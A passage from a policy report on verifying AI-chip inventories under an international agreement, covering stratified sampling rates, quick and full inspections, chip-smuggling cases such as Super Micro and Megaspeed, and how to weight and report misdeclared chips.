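Doubling the sample is expensive because chips declared as old often need a physical examination. Inspectors can reduce the cost by giving many chips a quick check and only some of them a full one, as nuclear inspectors do to find items that are missing part of their material.

Suppose an inspector who opens a server can recognize a Blackwell on sight but can't distinguish an H100 from an A100. A state can then fool the quick check only by mislabeling between H100-class and older chips, which gains it 0.7 H100e per item. The full checks need to be only frequent enough to catch that smaller gain, so inspectors use 0.7 as d<sub>h</sub> to calculate the second sample.

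| Performance class | Quick checks | Most that can pass a quick check (H100e) | Full checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class | 150 | 0 | 3 |
| H100-class | 171 | 0.7 | 80 |
| Older | 264 | 0.7 | 84 |
| All | 585 | | 167 |

The three full checks of Blackwells are a minimum for testing the quick check. If a quick check takes a fifth as much work as a full one, the plan takes as much work as 284 full checks. The inspectorate would then have a 95 percent chance of detection while using less than its original budget.

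This result depends heavily on the quick check, which is untested. If inspectors missed half of the disguised Blackwells at random, they could compensate by doubling the quick checks of older chips from 264 to 528. But a government could test its disguises beforehand and use only those that pass. The quick check would then be useless against them, and the 84 full checks would have a 62 percent chance of finding one. That is well below the target but much better than the original 34 percent.

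In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes a check for enforcing US export controls that also has two steps. Private auditors would visit data centers, check that the number of servers is right, and then inspect a few randomly chosen servers more closely. He estimates that if auditors visited larger sites more often, about 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This target is much stricter than finding one of several thousand false chips, but it is achievable because a count covers every server at the site.

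Grunewald estimates the cost at no more than $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit. However, a count shows only how many servers are present, so it wouldn't reveal a Blackwell server listed as an older one. The closer inspections would have to find any false class labels.

### Other cheap defenses

A minimum sampling rate is easier to negotiate than a formula. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors will check no class at less than half the Blackwell rate. The samples become 150, 143 and 150, a total of 443 checks, and the lowest chance of detection in the table rises from 34 to 82 percent. Allocating the same 443 checks by the largest-hidden-amount rule would raise it to 90 percent. The minimum is less efficient, but it offers some protection even if the inspectorate has misjudged what a state can hide.

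Electricity records can reveal disguised chips when they are all in one place. A hall of 4,546 older chips would draw about 3.6 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, while a hall with the same number of Blackwells running at full speed would draw about 10.9. The state could slow the Blackwells to reduce the draw, but it would lose much of the computing power it was trying to hide.

It could also scatter the Blackwells. Putting about 45 in each of 100 halls, each with 4,000 chips declared as older, would raise each hall's power draw by only about 2 percent, too little to attract attention. Random sampling would be just as likely to find the scattered chips as the concentrated ones, so inspectors should use it as well as checking power draw.

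Sales records offer a check that doesn't depend on what inspectors see in the server room. In the example, the state would have bought at least 204,546 Blackwells but declared only 200,000, and a manufacturer's list of serial numbers would reveal the difference.

The manufacturer may lose track of a chip after the first buyer resells it. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that companies notify the US government when controlled chips are exported or change owners. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), companies would have to report transfers of more than 100 controlled items to a foreign place or owner within a month. A smuggler could avoid the rule by dividing 4,546 chips into 46 sales of no more than 100, unless officials added related sales together.

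A remote test can help confirm where a chip is. The chip replies to trusted servers at known places, and the servers measure the delay. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests using this test first and then following up anomalies by video or in person. The test gives little information about chips in transit or storage. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself could fake the chip's location.

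### False labels for operator and region

A state can exploit unequal rates for operators or regions in the same way. If inspectors check a stratum at a share r of its planned rate, the chance that a violation there goes undetected rises from β to about β<sup>r</sup>. If β is 0.05, checking at half the planned rate raises that chance to the square root of 0.05, or 22 percent, so the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 percent. At a third of the planned rate, the chance of detection falls to 63 percent.

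These figures apply to military chips if the missing ones are a small share of the stratum. The example's stratum of 6,000 military Blackwells is too small for that, but the state could enlarge it by reclassifying 50,000 civilian Blackwells as military. The planned sample for the resulting 56,000 would be 42 chips. If inspectors had agreed to make half as many checks at military sites, they would have a 79 percent chance of detecting that 4,000 chips were missing.

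A lower rate for trusted operators would be more damaging because they have more chips. Hyperscalers have 656,000 of the country's million H100e, so inspectors would make about 197 of their 300 checks there. Halving the rate would save 98 checks but reduce the chance of detection to 78 percent for about two-thirds of the country's computing power. A small company could also join the trusted group by signing a management contract with a hyperscaler.

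Inspectors can confirm a chip's region more easily because they travel to the declared address. If the chip is somewhere else, they find an empty slot. Even so, the state can exploit a low regional rate without lying by moving chips to the remote province, declaring them correctly and removing them later. In the example, halving the rate in the border province would save only 15 checks, so the inspectorate would gain little for the risk.

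Inspectors should generally vary sampling rates only by labels they can confirm. For example, they must be able to tell a Blackwell from an older chip before sampling the two classes at very different rates. If they can't, they should plan for the largest hidden amount.

The border province example shows that being able to confirm a stratum's labels is not enough to justify a lower inspection rate. A lower rate is safe only if a cheater would have to falsify proportionally more items in that stratum. Older chips meet this condition if they are correctly labelled, because each has less computing power, but chips in a remote province do not, because a Blackwell there has as much computing power as one in the capital.

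### False buyers and missing chips in export cases

Export-control cases provide examples of false operator and region labels. They involve companies evading US law rather than a state deceiving an inspectorate, and prosecutors have not yet proved many of the claims in court.

The operator label was false in the Hao Global case, which ended in a plea agreement. According to The Wire China, a buyer named Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo through Hao Global for about $160 million. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who falsified its identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo's records would have shown the correct model and quantity of chips but the wrong user.

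The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that they arranged the sale of $2.5 billion in servers to a Southeast Asian company, knowing that the servers would go to China. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that the servers contained B200 and H200 chips. If the allegation is true, the paperwork gave the correct chip class but a false final operator and region.

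Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (October 2026). Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the indictment, which does not name Super Micro. The company says it is cooperating with investigators. In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge export documents, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

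Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived auditors who were checking the buyer's compliance (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). An inspectorate therefore can't rely on evidence that the inspected party prepares. Inspectors have to choose the chips and examine them in person.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how sales records can reveal a possible loss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processors by November 2025. Nvidia had cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors at the company's sites.

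The difference of 50,000 doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips, since some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* relays a German report that Nvidia's internal review found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

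The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers the next month, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The statement, published on November 17, 2026, confirmed that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), published ten days later, noted that the statement announced no charges.

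Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship the chips.

Singapore's police opened their own investigation in December 2025. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any of its chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since July 2025 and has never given Speedmatrix one.

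If all 136,000 chips had been declared and 50,000 were missing, seven random checks would have had a 96 percent chance of finding an empty slot. A loss this large relative to one operator's stock is easy to detect if inspectors have a list of serial numbers and the right to ask for any chip on it.

### The case for checking known risks more often

An opponent of equal rates could point out that the US government did not discover the Megaspeed discrepancies by random sampling. The Commerce Department says it investigated after noticing suspicious activity. Agencies with few inspectors also have to set priorities. Grunewald notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau makes about 1,500 checks a year on how foreign buyers use controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Avellar considers on-site inspections too expensive for routine use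 and recommends them for high-risk exports.

Evidence about an operator's past behavior is useful when the suspects are companies acting against their own government's wishes, because a smuggler with one shell company and one warehouse can't easily move its operation to a trusted hyperscaler. This evidence is less useful when a government controls all the operators and can choose the one that inspectors trust most.

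An inspectorate can act on good evidence with only a small loss of detection elsewhere. If it reserves 60 of its 300 checks for suspected sites and allocates the other 240 by computing power, the chance of detecting 10,000 missing H100e elsewhere falls only from 95 to 91 percent. A specific tip makes the reserved checks very effective. If 4,000 of a suspected operator's 20,000 Blackwells were missing, 14 checks there would have a 96 percent chance of finding an empty slot.

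If the inspectorate can get extra money to check suspected sites, it should keep the original 300 checks unchanged. If it has to use a reserve instead, the remaining sample should still cover every operator and region at the rate appropriate to its computing power. The evidence for a targeted check should come from sources that the inspected state can't easily manipulate, such as a foreign supplier's records. Otherwise, the state could create suspicion at one site to draw inspectors away from another.

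### Chips absent from the declaration

Sampling from a list cannot detect a chip that is not on it, whatever the strata. The IAEA's manual makes the same point about nuclear material: "Material not made available for inspection is clearly not safeguarded." It recommends additional tests, such as comparing what a shipper says it sent with what the receiver says it got.

Smuggling estimates suggest that a very large number of chips could be outside normal records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 66 times the example's goal quantity and roughly a third of China's total computing power, counting legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips.

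Epoch AI combined two methods to reach this estimate. First, it added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. Adjusting for false claims and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. It then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. Epoch AI notes that averaging two skewed distributions like these raises the median, which helps explain why the combined figure is close to the higher one.

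The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. In the first method, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have discovered about a quarter of all diverted computing power, partly because studies have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range for this share is wide, and the estimated total would be several times higher at 10 percent than at 80 percent. The second method relies on news reports about sellers, who may exaggerate their stock.

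CNAS's earlier estimate for 2024 alone had a median of about 140,000 chips and ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for that year is similar, at 169,000, but it is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI based much of its second method on the CNAS model.

Shipping records provide direct evidence of far less smuggling than the billions of dollars implied by the larger estimates. The research organization C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The records show a route that smugglers used, but not how much they moved by other routes.

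Smuggling also weakens the comparison with sales records. A manufacturer's books may record a chip as shipped to Singapore or Malaysia when it is in China. Inspectors who compared those books with China's declaration would not notice that the chip was missing from the declaration. They could notice a shortage in the country that had officially received it, provided that country was also part of the agreement and had to account for its imports.

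Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips through the supply chain than in discovering secret data centers. An inspectorate could begin with the factory's serial numbers and require each owner to show where its chips went. It would then check a random sample to see whether the chips were still at their recorded locations. The system would still miss chips made in a secret factory or sold before tracking began.

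## Estimating the inventory when chips turn up in the wrong stratum

Suppose inspectors check 36 of the 400,000 chips declared as older, as compute-weighted allocation requires, and find that one is a Blackwell. This proves the declaration false, but only for one chip and 2.2 H100e. To estimate how much the state has hidden in the whole class, the inspectors must decide how many other chips this one represents. The same question arises in business surveys when a firm listed as small turns out to be large.

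### Why the chip keeps its original weight

A chip's sampling weight is the number of declared chips it represents. Each of the 36 sampled chips represents 400,000/36, or about 11,111. The disguised Blackwell keeps this weight, so it adds 11,111 × 2.2, or about 24,400 H100e, to the estimate of hidden computing power.

The disguised chip should keep the weight of the older-chip stratum, because the state listed it there and its chance of selection was 36 in 400,000. As Tillé and Wilhelm explain, an estimate is right on average if every item has some chance of selection and inspectors divide each result by that chance. Inspectors check 150 of the 200,000 declared Blackwells, so each checked Blackwell represents only 1,333. Using that weight for the disguised chip would add only 2,900 H100e to the estimate, which is too low.

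A disguised chip that hides g H100e then contributes, on average over all possible samples,

$$\frac{36}{400{,}000}\times\frac{400{,}000}{36}\times g=g$$

With the weight from the Blackwell stratum, it contributes

$$\frac{36}{400{,}000}\times\frac{200{,}000}{150}\times g=0.12\,g$$

Giving the chip the weight of its true stratum would therefore miss, on average, 88 percent of the hidden computing power. If the state had hidden 10,000 H100e, the average estimate would be 1,200 H100e.

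Mulrow and Woodburn, in *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, tested similar choices for the US Internal Revenue Service, which samples company tax returns by size. They built a population of about 25,000 returns, put up to 5 percent of them in the wrong stratum, and drew 100 samples. With 3 percent misclassified, keeping the original weights gave an estimate of total assets within 0.03 percent of the truth. Moving each misclassified return to its true stratum and changing the population counts by one overstated total assets by 4 percent, with errors of almost 80 percent in some upper strata. In the chip example, that method would raise the estimated number of Blackwells from 200,000 to 200,001.

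The original weight is correct, but an estimate from a single year's inspection can still be far off. If 4,546 disguised Blackwells account for 10,000 hidden H100e, inspectors have a 66 percent chance of finding none and estimating zero, a 27 percent chance of finding one and estimating 24,400, and a 6 percent chance of finding more and estimating at least 48,900. These estimates average 10,000, but none of them is close to it. The standard error is about 15,500 H100e, and inspectors would need ten yearly samples to reduce it to 4,900, assuming the hidden amount stayed the same throughout.

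### Trimming and smoothing the weight

Survey statisticians call an item like the disguised Blackwell a stratum jumper. Favre Martinoz et al., in *A method of determining the winsorization threshold*, define it as a unit that would have been in a different stratum if the list had been accurate. They report that jumpers often make up 5 to 10 percent of the units in a survey, and that the usual estimates remain almost unbiased but can be very unstable.

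Many stratum jumpers are sites whose declarations were honest when they were made. *Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods* describes a French survey that keeps firms in its sample for two years at their original weights, even if they have since grown. A data center that replaced its A100s with Blackwells after its last declaration would produce the same kind of mismatch.

Statisticians often respond by reducing the weight. *Comment* (2007), part of a debate on survey weighting, notes that agencies have traditionally trimmed large adjustments to their weights because even a few unusual weights can greatly increase the variance. Trimming means setting a cap, such as 5,000 chips. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) found that, as expected, a lower cap produced more bias and less variance.

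Smoothing replaces the jumper's weight with an average. The software documented in Zardetto's *smooth.strat.jump* uses the average weight of the sampled items now in the jumper's true stratum, then rescales all the weights to keep their sum unchanged. The disguised Blackwell would join 150 others in the sample, and its weight would fall from 11,111 to about 1,410.

The table compares these methods when the state has hidden 10,000 H100e among the older chips and every other label is true. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and random variation.

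| Method | Weight of the disguised chip | Estimate if inspectors find one (H100e) | Average estimate (H100e) | Typical error (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 11,111 | 24,400 | 10,000 | 15,500 |
| Trimmed to 5,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 4,500 | 8,900 |
| Smoothed | 1,410 | 3,100 | 1,300 | 8,900 |
| Weight from the true stratum | 1,333 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Always report zero | None | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

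When methods are ranked by typical error, the correct one comes last, below reporting zero without inspecting anything, so typical error is a poor standard for the inspectorate. A business survey can accept a small bias in exchange for more stable estimates, because nobody gains much from the bias. In chip inspections, the bias always favors a state that hides strong chips among weak ones, and smoothing would erase most of the violation from the estimate.

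Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Smoothed weights worked well when they were unrelated to the quantity being measured, but could produce marked bias when they were related to it. The relation is very strong in the chip example, because a state's best strategy is to hide its chips in the class where each check represents the most chips.

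Zardetto acknowledges that smoothed weights no longer guarantee an unbiased estimate, and advises users to adjust them to match more recent outside totals. For chips, the obvious outside total is the manufacturer's sales. But if the sales records were good enough to correct the estimate, inspectors could compare them directly with the declaration and would have little need for the smoothed weights.

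The inspectorate can reduce the weight without adding bias by checking more chips. Bocci (2006) describes a Canadian workplace survey that raised its minimum sampling rates partly to limit the effect of stratum jumpers. If the minimum rate for older chips were half the Blackwell rate, a disguised Blackwell would stand for 2,667 chips and add about 5,900 H100e to the estimate.

### A table of declared and true classes

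Inspectors can also tabulate the sampled chips by declared and true class to show which false labels they found. They multiply each count by its original weight to estimate the number of chips in each cell. Sample counts are in parentheses.

| Declared class | Truly Blackwell-class | Truly H100-class | Truly older | All declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class | 200,000 (150) | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
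| H100-class | 0 | 380,000 (114) | 0 | 380,000 |
| Older | 11,111 (1) | 0 | 388,889 (35) | 400,000 |
| Estimated true total | 211,111 | 380,000 | 388,889 | 980,000 |

The bottom row gives estimates for the true classes as reporting domains. They add up to 1,024,400 H100e, or 24,400 more than declared, so the table breaks down the same estimate without making it more precise. In *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates*, Krapavickaitė (2022) found a similar result with simulated businesses that moved between size classes. The estimated total for all businesses stayed nearly unbiased, but the variance of the totals for individual classes rose sharply, especially for the smallest firms, because a few larger businesses that had moved into a class dominated its total.

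Small domains can produce impossible estimates. Eltinge (2004), in *Influential Observations from Rare Subpopulations in Establishment Surveys*, warned that the original weights may not account for membership in a rare group. If inspectors sample the older class without a military stratum and find their disguised Blackwell at a military site, they will estimate that military sites have 11,111 disguised chips, even though the military declared only 10,000 older chips in total.

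The table becomes more powerful, but riskier, if inspectors use it to correct counts of chips they have not sampled. They could turn each row into error rates, such as one in 36 for older chips, and apply those rates in other regions or later years. Krapavickaitė describes Dutch research that estimated such rates for firms' industry codes from an audit sample, changes in the business register and expert judgment. The researchers assumed that errors in different firms' codes were independent. *Quantifying the effect of classification errors on the accuracy of mixed-source statistics* used repeated simulation to find how much such errors bias turnover estimates for the car trade and increase their variance.

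For chips, the simulation would have the same weakness as the sample. If inspectors found no disguised chip among the 36, no simulated chip would ever change class.

These methods also assume that errors are accidental. In *Sampling Administrative Records*, Mulrow and Jones proposed a way to correct tax strata, explicitly assuming that every return was equally likely to be misclassified. That was plausible because about three-quarters of the 3,449 errors they found came from extra digits, mostly when someone entered dollars and cents as whole dollars. Such mistakes usually moved small companies into strata that the tax service sampled heavily or completely, where it would find them. The few errors in the lowest stratum mattered much more because each sampled return there represented 286 returns.

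A state that disguises chips makes only the second kind of error. It moves strong chips into the least-sampled class, can put them all in one region, and can stop or start after seeing an inspection. Error rates from one site or year are therefore a poor guide to those from another. An estimate with the original weights needs no assumptions about error rates, because its randomness comes from the inspectors' own selection. It does require inspectors to draw at random from the whole class and identify each chip correctly.

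Correcting labels only among the strongest chips wouldn't solve the problem either. Burger, van Delden and Scholtus (2015) found in a case study that shifting effort from classifying smaller firms correctly to classifying large ones correctly had almost no net effect on accuracy, because new bias offset the gain in precision.

### A large quick sample and a small careful one

The best way to improve the estimate is to collect more data from the older class. Inspectors can do this with the same quick and full checks they use to detect false labels. Statisticians call this method two-phase, or double, sampling. Yang and colleagues trace it to a 1938 paper by Neyman and note that it works if the cheap measurement is correlated with the expensive one.

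Suppose that after finding the disguised chip, the inspectorate has enough capacity for the equivalent of another 300 full checks and uses it all on older chips. If a quick check again takes a fifth as much work as a full one, inspectors could make 1,000 quick checks, then fully examine every chip that looks suspicious and a random selection of the rest, about 100 chips in all. They could then use the full checks to estimate how many disguised chips the quick checks missed and correct the results.

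If 10,000 H100e are hidden, 300 full checks alone would give a standard error of about 5,400. The two-phase plan would give about 3,600 if quick checks revealed 95 percent of disguised Blackwells, but 5,100 if they revealed 80 percent. The improvement nearly disappears at 80 percent because the 100 full checks have to account for the missed chips, and each missed chip they find stands for more than 4,000 others.

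Double sampling is valid even if the errors are deliberate, as long as the careful sample is random and its results are correct. But if every disguise passed the quick check, the standard error would be about 9,300, larger than if inspectors had made only full checks. The inspectorate should therefore use quick checks only if a trial has shown that they work.

### What to do after finding a misdeclared chip

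Inspectors should first confirm the chip's true class by examining the hardware, because one mistake would add 24,400 H100e to the estimate. They should then record the chip's identifier, site, operator, declared and true class, original stratum and weight, along with how they confirmed the class and when the operator says it installed the chip. Zardetto's software keeps a similar record for each jumper, including the number of other units that moved between the same two strata. A single Blackwell among the older chips could be a clerical error, but several moves in the same direction would be harder to explain as one.

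The inspectors should also check the rest of the server and the hall around it. If all eight chips in the server are Blackwells, the inspectors have proved that eight labels are false. But they should multiply only the randomly drawn chip by 11,111 when estimating the inventory. They found the other seven by following up on that chip, which already represents such cases in the estimate.

Inspectors should then draw a second random sample from the whole older class, as they would after finding an empty Blackwell slot. This sample should have 264 checks, the number needed to detect disguised Blackwells as reliably as missing ones. The inspectorate should publish this number beforehand so that neither side can dispute it after seeing the results.

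The estimate after a finding should come from the second sample alone. Pooling all 300 checks would bias the estimate downward, because the inspectorate extends the sample only when the first 36 checks find something. The extra checks would reduce the high estimates, but inspections that missed the hidden chips would still give an estimate of zero. If 10,000 H100e were hidden, the pooled estimate would average about 4,200 over all inspections. When inspectors draw a second sample, the estimate from that sample alone averages 10,000, with a standard error of about 5,700.

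The strata and weights should stay fixed until the round is over, since moving chips between strata halfway through would change the weights of chips already drawn. For the next round, the response should depend on the second sample:

- If it finds no other false label and the operator can document an honest mistake, the inspectorate can correct that chip's entry and keep the strata.
- If it finds another disguised chip, inspectors can no longer rely on the class labels to justify a low sampling rate. They should require a new declaration for the class and plan for the largest amount that each item could hide.
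- If the false labels are all at one site or operator, the inspectorate can make it a separate stratum with extra checks, but should keep the planned rates elsewhere.

The published result should first state that inspectors have proved one of the 36 sampled chips declared as older was a Blackwell. The estimate of 24,400 H100e should appear only with its range. The usual formula gives a standard error of 24,400, as large as the estimate, and a 95 percent range that begins below zero. An exact calculation for one false chip in 36 gives a range of about 280 to 58,000 disguised Blackwells, or 600 to 128,000 H100e. That range justifies a second sample but not an accusation about the amount.

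If the second sample finds three disguised chips, the estimate is 10,000 H100e, with a range of about 2,000 to 29,000. If it finds none, inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that the capacity hidden by disguised Blackwells is less than about 9,900 H100e.

The estimate needs a range even when an inspection finds nothing. After 36 clean checks, the estimate of hidden computing power is zero, but as many as 32,000 of the chips declared as older models could still be Blackwells, which would amount to 70,000 H100e of hidden computing power. The inspectorate should publish that upper limit instead of the zero, because other governments may read a zero as proof that the declaration is true.
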